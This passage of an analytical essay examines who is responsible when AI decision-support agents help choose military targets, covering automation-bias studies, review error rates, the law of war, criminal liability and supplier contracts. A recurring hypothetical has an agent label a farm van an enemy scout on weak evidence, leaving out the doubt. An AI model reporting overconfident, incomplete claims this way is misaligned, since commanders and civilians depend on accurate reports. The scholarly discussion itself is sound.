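Psychologists have studied automation bias for decades, mainly in aviation and medicine. The 2026 paper on causal caution cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), which found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have many things to attend to. Military crews have made errors both by trusting automated systems too much and by trusting them too little. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot missile batteries killed three people after an automated aid misidentified aircraft and crews followed a practice of relying on the automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after, according to Kahn and colleagues, rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

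*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports one of the largest experiments on the subject. 9,000 adults in nine countries judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could change the answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They decided at random whether its advice was right.

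Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time after receiving advice. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 19 per cent for people least familiar with AI, 29 per cent for those moderately familiar and 22 per cent for those most familiar. Some familiarity with AI may therefore make people more trusting than either none or a lot. But changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right.

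Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were of similar age and had also attended university. They measured errors in easier rounds where the AI adviser contradicted the participant's first answer.

| Outcome when the AI contradicted the first answer | Cadets (516 trials) | Public (1,592 trials) |
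|---|---|---|
| Participant switched to wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Participant rejected correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups. In both groups, people stuck to a wrong answer far more often than they gave up a right one.

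Kahn and colleagues take this as evidence that military training can reduce automation bias. It may, but other explanations are possible. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77 per cent correct when practising. The public scored 52 per cent, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser.

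The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference. The researchers regard this as well-calibrated trust, but the "extensively tested" adviser was no more likely to be right in this experiment, even though trusting a tested system more is sensible in general. An officer who is told that her planning software is "tested" may also trust it too much if the testers never tried it on anything like her task.

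The experiment also differs from work with a language model in ways that probably made wrong advice easier to resist. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a commander often sees the machine's list first. The advice was only "friendly" or "enemy", with no explanation. In the easier rounds, participants could check the answer against a picture. The experiment could not test whether people overlook dangers that an adviser fails to mention, a main worry about ranked lists.

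Civilian studies give some idea of how a model's written reasons affect people's trust in its answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues asked people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Their estimates improved when the researchers rewrote the explanations to reflect the probabilities the model assigned to its answers. Kim, Liao and colleagues found something similar in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of an AI search engine. When the search engine's answers began by expressing doubt in the first person, people agreed with them less and got more questions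 right.

None of this measures how officers respond to a drafted plan. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that language models are hard to study in the usual way because they converse, produce complex text and serve many purposes. Whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile has one right answer, but a plan may have the right target, the wrong route and a doubtful estimate of civilian deaths, so a commander may be right to accept one part and wrong to accept another.

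### Twenty wrong nominations in a thousand

Suppose a system nominates 1,000 targets and 20 are wrong. A check that catches 90 per cent of the errors lets 2 through, and one that catches 30 per cent lets 14 through. If the reviewers also pass every correct nomination, the first check approves 982 targets and the second approves 994. The reviewers would find it hard to tell which check they had, because about 99.8 per cent of approvals are right under the first and 98.6 per cent under the second.

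The reviewers will also learn little from experience. An officer who reviews 30 of these nominations has a better than even chance of never seeing a wrong one, and may reasonably start to think checking is a waste of time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A more accurate system can therefore lead to more wrongful strikes. If engineers reduce the wrong nominations from 20 to 5, but reviewers relax and catch only 30 per cent of them, an average of 3.5 get through, compared with 2 before.

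Adding a second reviewer helps only if the two miss different errors. Two independent checks that each catch 30 per cent would let through about 10 of the 20 errors. If both reviewers read the same machine-written summary, they will probably miss the same errors, and the number that get through will stay close to 14.

Stricter checking can also lead reviewers to reject correct advice. If the reviewers who catch 18 errors also reject 5 per cent of the 980 correct nominations, they turn down 49 good targets, and only about a quarter of their rejections are justified. The cadets' readiness to reject correct advice suggests that this is a realistic problem. Wrongly rejecting a warehouse as a target may cause a day's delay, but rejecting a warning about a real ambush could get the convoy's crew killed.

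A commander who knew that her staff's check caught only 30 per cent of errors could not plead ignorance if a target that passed the check turned out to be a family's house. If her superiors had assured her that it caught 90 per cent, she could plead ignorance, and they would have to explain where they got the figure. Usually nobody has such a figure. Airport security services estimate how many weapons their screeners catch by showing them fake images of weapons among the real luggage. A headquarters could test its staff in the same way by mixing deliberately wrong target nominations with the real ones, provided that software blocks any planted target from reaching a strike order.

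### A duty to verify, and its limits

One could argue that ignorance almost never excuses a commander who relies on a language model. These models are widely known to make things up sometimes, so anyone who uses one to help decide whom to kill has a duty to check its output. An officer who skips the check commits the "benighting act", the failure that leaves her ignorant. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, takes this view of intelligence in general. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, he told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify the accuracy of its intelligence.

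In the same interview he gave a reason to doubt that commands can do it. He said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades when the armed forces focused on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work.

An agent's advice can require more checking than one person can manage. Suppose the agent lists ten threats to the convoy, each with a paragraph containing twelve factual claims, and tracing a claim to its source takes five minutes. Checking the list would take one officer ten hours, which is more time than there is before the convoy leaves. Ten people could check it in an hour, and one officer could check a list with a single threat in the same time. In cases like this, the advice is "impossible to verify" only because someone has asked for more of it than the staff can check. Klare reports that many analysts expect more errors as the time for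 review shrinks.

Some claims are hard to verify even with plenty of people. The convoy commander may not be allowed to see an intercept or may not know the language. Before AI, she faced the same limits and relied on a linguist who had listened to the call and could vouch for what it meant. If a model has summarised ten thousand calls that no human has heard, she has nobody to ask. Someone can still listen to the few calls that the recommendation cites, but not to all the others that might show the van's owner talking only about the harvest.

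How far the duty extends therefore depends on what the commander didn't know. A commander and her staff can usually check the main facts about a target against the original video or report, so ignorance of those facts is a poor excuse if they never looked. They can find the basis of a recommendation only if the system provides logs and allows repeated runs. No individual can establish from one recommendation how reliable the system is on a given kind of task. That takes hundreds of cases with known answers, so it is a job for whoever approved the tool.

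However, a commander can know that relying on an agent is risky without knowing its error rate. A hunter who fires at a rustling bush is at fault because he knew he couldn't see what was behind the leaves. Similarly, a commander who knows that nobody has tested the agent on this kind of task, and that nobody can check its claim about the van, knows enough about the risk that ignorance does not excuse her for acting on the claim. She may have to leave the van alone or send someone to look at it, though the danger to the convoy may excuse her if it leaves her no better choice.

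Ignorance is a much better excuse for someone who had no reason to suspect a problem. A duty officer who receives a report in the standard format, signed by a competent analyst and with no sign of a chatbot's help, may act on it in good faith after the normal checks. The same applies to an officer who relies on a trusted test report that turns out to be wrong. In Simpson's case of the tank plan, a commander cannot assess the plan by the principles of her profession, so she may have to depend heavily on such reports.

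### Losing the skill to judge a plan

Commanders can check a recommendation only if they could have recognised a good one without help. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026), Ringquist and Thompson, who teach at the US Army's staff college, worry that this ability will decline. They build on Aristotle's view that people acquire practical wisdom by practice, much as they become brave by doing brave things. A commander who repeatedly defers to software gets into the habit of deferring. They call the resulting decline "moral deskilling" and think it can happen even when the software improves the decisions. They don't oppose using AI, and say that someone who routinely ignores helpful tools lacks prudence.

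Ringquist and Thompson argue their case without measurements, but at least one study in medicine has measured a related loss of skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), studied four Polish clinics that had introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. Before the clinics adopted the software, doctors found at least one growth of the relevant kind in 28.4 per cent of patients. Afterwards, in examinations done without the software, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

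Those doctors did worse when the software was off, but a commander could do worse even while using it, because she no longer notices what is wrong with its plans. Much of what she needs to notice is not in any manual, such as the fact that refuelling at night always takes longer than the schedule allows. Today's senior officers mostly learned such things by writing plans themselves and seeing them fail. A captain who has only ever edited machine drafts may read a plan in 2040 that allows too little time for night refuelling and not notice the problem.

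She would then have a fairly good excuse, because she could not have noticed the fault and didn't choose to be trained that way. Her teachers and superiors would have a weaker excuse, because they can foresee this loss today.

Aviation has faced a similar problem, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. Planning independently of the software can turn up missing options and would also keep a military staff in practice, but it would take up many of the hours the software was supposed to save.

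## What the law of war and criminal law require of planners and commanders

The commander's ignorance about the van also matters in law. Lawyers ask separately whether her state broke the law of war, whether the strike was a war crime, and whether any individual is criminally liable, and her ignorance affects each answer differently. The state's duties mostly concern what its forces hit and how carefully they checked, whereas war crimes depend on what somebody intended or knew.

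Software has no duties under the law of war or criminal law. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) quotes the US law of war manual, which states that the rules on attacks bind persons, not weapons. A government therefore cannot defend an unlawful strike by showing that a language-model agent wrote the target list.

### Precautions in attack

Forces may attack only military objectives, combatants, and civilians who are directly taking part in the fighting. The farm workers were none of these. The Minab analysis in Just Security treats this rule as objective, so a strike on civilians breaks it on its face, whatever the attacker believed. The United States reads the rule more leniently and accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target was lawful. On that reading, the legality of the van strike depends largely on how well the staff had checked the target.

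Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires anyone who plans an attack, or decides to launch one, to take all feasible steps to check that the target is not civilian. They must also choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, and refrain from attacking if they expect that harm to be excessive. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but Just Security describes these duties as binding custom. Because the duties apply to planners, they cover the staff officer who instructs the agent as well as the commander who approves its list.

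The article also requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout an operation. Spadaro thinks this implies that commanders must understand how their weapons work, although no treaty explicitly requires it. The same reasoning seems to apply to software that recommends targets.

Under the Protocol, a person is presumed to be a civilian if there is doubt, and a similar presumption applies to buildings such as schools and houses. An agent that writes "enemy vehicle scouting the route" on weak evidence leaves out the doubt that should have triggered the presumption.

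How much checking is feasible depends on the situation, the time available and the resources. If a targeting cell of 20 people, each working eight hours a day, finds 20 possible targets a day, it can spend eight hours of work on each. If new software proposes 400 a day, the cell has 24 minutes for each. If 24 minutes then counted as all the checking that is feasible, the army could cut its legal duty to civilians by 95 per cent just by installing software.

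It makes more sense to ask what the force could have done about each target, including waiting a day or attacking fewer targets. Article 57 applies to the people who plan attacks, and they also plan the pace. Military needs still count, so 24 minutes may be all that is feasible for a launcher about to fire, but not for a warehouse that can be attacked later.

Software can also make more checking feasible. If a program can compare all 400 database entries with the latest satellite images overnight, an army that owns it cannot claim that it had too few analysts to look for outdated entries. According to Just Security, target data must at least be reasonably current. For fixed buildings, machines can speed up the work of checking this.

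Spadaro points out that a breach of these precautions is not in itself an international crime. It can make the state responsible, and the state may then owe reparation, but a prosecutor who wants to charge an individual has to prove more than the breach.

### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

Article 8 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians or civilian objects. Article 30 requires the accused to have acted with intent and knowledge, unless a provision sets a different standard. For future consequences, the court's appeals judges have required the accused to have been aware that the consequences were virtually certain.

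The convoy commander meant to destroy an enemy scout. If she carelessly trusted the agent, she was negligent, but she did not intend to attack farm workers. Even if she knew that 5 per cent of the agent's entries were wrong, she was far from virtually certain that this entry was wrong. Just Security likewise concludes that, in cases involving stale databases, a "should have known" standard is unlikely to sustain a prosecution under Article 8.

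Responsibility is harder to judge across many strikes. Suppose an officer approves 100 strikes from such lists, each with a 5 per cent chance of hitting civilians by mistake. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4 per cent, so she can be almost certain that her orders will hit civilians. She has probably still not committed the crime of attacking civilians, because that requires directing a particular attack at them, and she had good reason to think each target lawful. But a general who sees the error rate and keeps the programme running is in a weaker legal position than someone who approved a single strike.

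Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, which lies between intent and negligence, is enough to make an attack on civilians a war crime. A driver who sees a blind bend and overtakes anyway because he is late is reckless, while one who fails to notice the bend is negligent. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", and the Red Cross commentary on the Protocol takes that word to include recklessness. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted this reading when it tried a general over the siege of Sarajevo. ICC judges, however, have required direct intent for the corresponding crime in the Rome Statute.

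The dispute matters a great deal for decision support. A commander who knows the agent is untested on this kind of task, and approves the strike when she could have sent a drone to look, fits the description of recklessness quite well. Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), expects the law to move towards tests based on risk, such as whether the user could foresee and understand the danger. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the commander knew of a serious risk, and a general warning that chatbots make mistakes would probably not be enough. When Bo wrote, nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or AI-enabled targeting system.

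American prosecutors can also bring war crimes charges under the federal War Crimes Act, which covers civilians as well as soldiers. Its offenses include murder and intentionally causing serious injury, but according to Just Security, it excludes collateral damage and deaths in a lawful attack.

### Dereliction of duty

US military law allows a much lesser charge, dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. The prosecution must show that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. It does not have to show that she intended to hit a civilian.

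Suppose standing orders require the approver to compare every entry with an image less than a week old. A captain who approves the van without opening the image is derelict, even if the image would have shown her nothing. If the orders say only that a human must "review" the list, her lawyer can argue that she reviewed it. How precisely an army writes its procedures can therefore make dereliction easier or harder to prove.

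The table sets out how a commander's state of mind would affect each charge in the case of the van.

| What the commander knew or did | Attack on civilians under the Rome Statute | "Wilful" attack under Additional Protocol I | Dereliction under US military law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the van carried civilians | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Saw a serious risk and took it without good reason | Probably not | Yes, on the Red Cross reading | Yes, if she neglected a duty |
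| Should have seen the risk but didn't | No | No | Yes, if she neglected a duty |
| Made every feasible check | No | No | No |

Dereliction applies only to people under military law, chiefly those in uniform, so it would not normally cover a civilian analyst at an intelligence agency or an engineer at a software company. According to Just Security, the failure must also be tied to a specific person. That can be difficult when ten people have each relied on the previous person's check, even if the procedure as a whole was plainly negligent.

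### Superior responsibility

Military commanders can also be liable for crimes they did not order. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a court must find that:

- the commander had effective control over the subordinates who committed the crimes,
- she knew, or should have known, that they were committing or about to commit them, and
- she failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crimes or to refer them to the authorities.

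Civilian superiors can be held responsible only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded clear information about them. Just Security applies this stricter test to commanders, which makes the doctrine seem harder to use against them than it is.

Some lawyers have proposed treating an autonomous weapon as the commander's subordinate. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias argue that a commander can withdraw or replace the weapon, or confine it to an area, much as she can a soldier. Spadaro replies that a commander can do this with any weapon, including a cannon, which nobody considers a subordinate. Commanders control soldiers by training them, appealing to their common sense and threatening them with punishment. A commander cannot discipline an autonomous weapon or send it for trial, so she lacks the powers over it that the courts mean by effective control.

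Spadaro also argues that a superior is liable only if a subordinate committed a complete crime, including its mental element, and that a machine has no guilty mind. Buchan and Tsagourias answer that the outward act should be enough. They compare the machine to a soldier with an excuse such as diminished mental capacity, whose commander can still be liable for failing to stop him. Spadaro objects that such excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine can never form the intent.

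Her second argument is more damaging because it also applies to human subordinates. If an operator could not foresee what the weapon would do, he lacks the mental element of a crime, so no superior at any level has a crime to answer for.

A planning agent is more like a subordinate than a missile is. Like a captain on the staff, it takes orders in ordinary language, divides up the work, passes parts of it to other agents and reports back. Research on how people react to machines partly supports the comparison. Oimann and Salatino (2025) describe an experiment by Kneer and Christen in which people in Japan, Germany and the United States judged a case based on Sparrow's. Many were willing to hold the autonomous weapon itself morally responsible. Japanese participants held the commander equally responsible whether she sent the weapon or a human pilot, while German and American participants held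 her more responsible when she sent the weapon.

Participants still blamed the commander who sent the machine less than they blamed a human pilot who did what the machine did. They seemed to assign some of the pilot's responsibility to no one. Oimann and Salatino think the theory of command responsibility for AI looks sound but advise caution in practice, partly because experiments suggest that commanders have a weaker sense of causing what happens when they act through others.

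None of this resolves Spadaro's legal objections. The agent cannot form an intent or be punished, even if its reports read like a captain's. In one respect, it resembles a subordinate who commits a crime even less than the weapon does, because the weapon carries out the attack, while the agent only writes a list that humans act on.

Those humans are subordinates in the full legal sense. If an officer knowingly approves strikes on civilians whom an agent has listed as targets, his superior can be liable for failing to stop him. The measures that courts have expected of superiors also suit a headquarters that uses agents. A superior can teach the staff the software's weaknesses, decide which tasks they may give it, and demand reports on strikes that went wrong.

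Past errors also make later ones harder to excuse. Spadaro argues that no one may be criminally liable for a first malfunction, but it puts the operator and his superior on notice, and the superior may have to withdraw the system until it is fixed. This argument works well for a weapon that repeats the same fault. With an agent, a defence lawyer could say that the earlier mistake came from a different request or another company's model, so it gave no warning of the later one.

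### Unpunished mistakes, with and without AI

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics exaggerate the accountability problem. A soldier who destroys a civilian vehicle because he mistakes it for a tank has committed no war crime, and neither has the operator of a normally reliable cruise missile that malfunctions and kills civilians. The law already leaves such deaths unpunished, so Heller thinks an accountability gap from autonomous weapons matters only if it is "larger than the ones that currently exist". He expects it to be smaller because he thinks machines will misidentify fewer targets.

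Bo accepts that the law already has this gap but disputes the comparison. Armed forces mostly use AI together with people, and each side's mistakes lead the other to make more. In the case of the van, the agent misread the evidence, a tired officer believed its paragraph, and the commander had eight minutes to decide. Recording this as either a human error or a machine error makes little sense. Armies also don't publish reliable figures on how often human staffs pick the wrong target, and without those figures no one can show that machines do better.

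Bo also denies that the existing gap is inevitable. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how everyone involved in a bad strike can believe that someone else is at fault. The analyst thinks the commander pushed for a low casualty estimate, and the commander thinks he acted on good information. Calling the result a "mistake" can hide a failure of the whole process. Bo wants criminal law to pay more attention to omissions, such as a failure to supervise, and to risks that people knowingly took.

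Heller is right that if no one would have gone to prison for a human analyst's honest error, the absence of a conviction after an agent's error does not show that AI created a gap in responsibility. But the result of his test depends on whether one compares the rate of mistaken strikes or their number. Suppose human staffs prepare 100 strikes with an error rate of 4 per cent, and staffs using AI prepare 1,000 with an error rate of 2 per cent. The error rate halves, but if nobody is liable for any of the mistaken strikes, the number for which no one is held responsible rises from 4 to 20.

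Bo's proposed broad offence of taking unjustified risks could apply to a reckless general, but prosecutors might find it easier to use against the captain whose name is on the approval, as Bo's own examples from aviation suggest. Changing the law would help most if the new law also applied to the people who set the pace and chose the tools.

### Whether weapons reviews reach decision support

Lawyers can stop some problems before anyone uses a system. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A planning agent is hardly a weapon, but software that changes how an army chooses its targets is arguably part of a method of warfare. States have not settled whether Article 36 covers such software.

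Even a state that wanted to review an agent would face the same difficulty that testers face with open-ended tasks. The review would have to approve particular uses, and the approval would have to lapse when the staff or the supplier changed something important. Bo also asks whether the reviewers could be criminally liable. She quotes the lawyer Paola Gaeta, who thinks they might be liable for a serious failure if the duty under Article 36 falls on individuals as well as states.

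The January 2023 text of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 also requires legal reviews, but only of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. It excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", which makes it harder to argue that the directive covers a planning agent.

If the Pentagon treated a target-ranking agent as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, the agent would need realistic testing against an enemy who tries to deceive it, trained operators, auditable data sources and a legal review. It would not need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which the Pentagon's directive requires only for certain autonomous weapons. Those weapons need new approval after a substantial change to their algorithms or intended targets. A platform that replaces its language model every few months would have difficulty complying with such a rule, but such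 frequent changes are also a reason to have the rule.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline for updating the directive and requires a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September. In late July, Just Security still described the update as pending. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version.

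Other parts of the memorandum may matter more for decision support. They require a policy on the use of AI in national security systems generally, also within 90 days, and standard methods for testing such AI within 120 days. The memorandum keeps commanders "responsible and accountable", but that passage concerns free speech, surveillance and Americans' privacy, not the choice of targets abroad.

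Some people want the revised directive to go further. In a letter of 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how the directive would prevent friendly fire caused by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) proposes applying the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon to software as well. The definition would then cover a program that commands a swarm of drones on its own but not an agent whose list a human must approve, even though CSIS also says the directive should reach any agent whose actions can lead to a kill.

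The revision could equally loosen the rules. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that an earlier Pentagon order implied a reassessment of existing restraints. Congress may protect some of those restraints. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (2026) reports that a Senate defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. NOTUS describes those testing rules as concerning fully autonomous weapons, so writing them into law would not change the rules for planning agents.

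### International rules

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of talks. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

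The decision concerns weapons, so software that drafts options for a human to approve will probably fall outside the text unless the drafters include it. Some earlier work in Geneva is still relevant to such software. Under the 2019 guiding principles, people should not treat these systems as if they were human, and states should use them within a responsible chain of command. Spadaro finds that states broadly agree on keeping a human chain of command, but not on how much control the people in it must have.

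Instruments on military AI as a whole have a broader scope but place weaker demands on states. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers decision support as well as weapons. States that endorse it agree to give military AI well-defined uses and to train its users to resist automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding, and neither is the Blueprint for Action that many governments endorsed at a summit in Seoul in 2024. A 2024 UN General Assembly resolution affirms that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle, but does not specify what a planner must check. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

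National policies also differ. The Cove, an Australian Army website, identifies three policy formulas on AI targeting among Australia's coalition partners, although all rest on the same law of war. An American and a British officer in a joint headquarters could therefore review the same target list from an AI agent under different instructions.

### Legal gaps and moral gaps

A legal gap exists when no rule makes anyone liable for a harm, but people may still be morally responsible for it. If the convoy commander approved the strike recklessly, she is to blame for the farm workers' deaths, even if she is not liable under the Rome Statute. Legislators could close that gap by making such recklessness a crime, and her superiors could narrow it by ordering a specific check.

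Simpson and Müller describe a moral gap in which everyone took proper care and no one deserves blame. New laws cannot close this gap, because convicting someone under a rule that does not require fault would not make that person blameworthy. Spadaro has a related reason for opposing the extension of superior responsibility, which is that people in nominal control might then be punished for what they could not foresee.

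In such a case, a state can still compensate the families without proof that any individual is guilty, and the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed a system of "war torts" that would require states to do so. States must also investigate credible allegations of serious violations, even before anyone has confirmed them. An investigation can establish why the van was on the list and who accepted the risk. Those findings are much of what answerability requires, if the families are allowed to read them.

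## The responsibility of those who build, supply and authorise the systems

An investigator who wants to know why the van was on the list will have questions for people outside the headquarters. Engineers at an AI company trained the model, an integrator such as Palantir connected it to military data, a testing office may have tried it out, and senior officials allowed officers to use it. None of them had heard of the convoy, but if Simpson's argument about AlphaGo is right, they are more likely than the commander to deserve the blame.

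### From the commander to the institution

Simpson holds that when a system proposes a plan no human would have proposed, a commander can judge the plan only by the system's general reliability. The people who buy, test and approve the system have to establish that reliability. He concludes that if the commander uses the system as they directed, responsibility and any blame fall mainly on the individuals or the body that authorised it and regulates its use. As in his work with Müller, he accepts that nobody deserves blame if the institution took a proportionate risk.

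Simpson's evidence that such surprising plans can be valuable comes from games and simulations. Besides AlphaGo, he cites an AI pilot's 5–0 win in simulated dogfights. The AI often fired head-on at the approaching aircraft. Human pilots avoid this attack because they might crash, and militaries forbid it in training. Simpson leaves open whether the tactic would work in real air combat.

The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that an institution can establish how reliable the system is. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of the program, played 4.9 million games against itself, and each had a clear winner. A testing office has only a limited number of exercises, in which colleagues play the enemy. Simpson points out that real enemies adapt, and that even after a battle nobody can know how the rejected plan would have turned out. He uses these points to show that a commander has to trust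 the system to some extent, but they apply equally to the people who approve it. Those people still bear a lot of responsibility, since they decided that others would rely on the system, but the commander shouldn't treat their approval as proof that it is reliable.

Simpson also assumes that the authorising institution is separate from the user. In Maven, staff can build their own agents and choose the model, so the person who decides that a tool is good enough may be a captain who works alongside the user and has never tested software.

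### Whether a commander must follow the advice

Simpson concludes that a commander has a duty to follow an AI system's plans if they would achieve her objective with less danger to her troops and to civilians, and her military knows this. He contrasts her with a patient, who may refuse a treatment that an AI recommends but nobody can explain to him, because he bears the risk himself. A commander who rejects a better plan because nobody can explain it puts other people at risk, including soldiers who must obey her.

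No planning tool has a public record that meets this condition. Even if one did, a commander would not be justified in following it every time. Suppose she and a proven system disagree about 100 plans, and the system is right about 70 of them. If she had to adopt one policy for all 100, she should follow the system. But suppose that in ten cases she has fresh information the system lacks, such as a drone picture of infantry in the town, and she is right in eight. If she follows her own judgement in those ten and the system in the other 90, she will be right 76 times instead of 70. So she should give the system's record proper weight and have a reason when she departs from it. She must also reject any plan she expects to cause excessive civilian harm, however good the system's record is.

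Under American doctrine, a commander cannot pass her responsibility to the people who approved her equipment. Lukas Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* cites US Navy Regulations, which make a captain responsible for her ship even when she is away from the bridge. If a negligent collision happens while she is asleep in her cabin, the navy relieves her of command.

This conflicts with Simpson less than it seems, because a commander can lose a command without being guilty. An inquiry could require the convoy commander to account for the strike on the van and still find that the fault lay with the people who approved the agent. But doctrine rules out Simpson's stronger claim that command responsibility itself moves to the institution.

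Filler and Simpson disagree more sharply about certificates. Filler imagines an algorithm that learned in cities to flag certain behaviour as hostile. In the countryside the same behaviour may be ordinary civilian activity, and Filler holds that responsibility for the failure then lies with the person who relied on the system's certification without judging the context. Simpson would agree if that person never checked that the system suited the setting, because he leaves that task to her. She can do it only if the certificate states where the system was tested.

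### What each supplier can know and control

Filler divides responsibility by role. Developers answer for design limitations they could foresee, operators for judging the context, commanders for authorising use, and states for the surrounding laws and institutions. The scheme is sensible, but it gives no separate role to the integrator or the testing office, and both can cause errors that neither the developer nor the commander would notice.

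A developer can measure how often its model makes things up and which requests it refuses, and can change both by retraining. It usually can't predict what a particular headquarters will ask, but the AI companies know more about their military customers than an ordinary software seller does. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. The agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI allow the companies to receive briefings on military missions and threats. An amendment to OpenAI's contract also allows its engineers to work at combatant commands. If one of those engineers saw officers ranking targets with an agent that nobody had tested for that purpose, OpenAI would struggle to argue that it couldn't have known.

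The four companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own products. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest. She is right, and the Pentagon should not rely on such forecasts alone. The forecasts are still useful as a record of what each company foresaw.

The integrator turns a general model into a targeting tool. It decides how the model reaches military records, what standing instructions accompany an officer's question, and whether an empty database field appears on the officer's screen as "owner unknown" or not at all. Tillipman (2026) explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that when a model reaches the armed forces through an integrator's platform, a separate commercial agreement between the integrator and the developer may govern its use. The developer's own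 contract with the Pentagon may then not determine how the model is used in the field.

A testing office is best placed to examine the model, the platform and the human reviewers together, if it has the data and staff. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, questions whether the Pentagon can get enough data about proprietary systems to monitor them. It also says the Pentagon has sharply cut its work on testing major weapons and assessing risks to civilians. Jack Shanahan, the retired general, told DefenseScoop that officials should be more open about how they work with the four companies to understand their testing.

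Senior officials know least about any single recommendation, but they control the deadlines, the number of reviewers and the tests a tool must pass. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed an AI strategy stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as Tillipman quotes it. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. If the board waived a test that would have shown the agent mistaking farm vans for scouts, its members would bear more responsibility for that mistake than the officer who typed the request.

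### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a supplier and its military customer fought publicly over who decides what a model may do. The Pentagon's digital and AI office, CDAO (2025), had announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, each with a ceiling of $200 million. Anthropic's was a two-year prototype agreement, a type of contract outside the government's main purchasing rules, so its safeguards depended largely on what the two sides negotiated.

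In his strategy dated 9 January (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth ordered the under secretary for research and engineering to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, according to Defense One (2026). Tillipman gives the deadline as 180 days and reads the strategy as aimed at models' built-in refusals as well as contract clauses.

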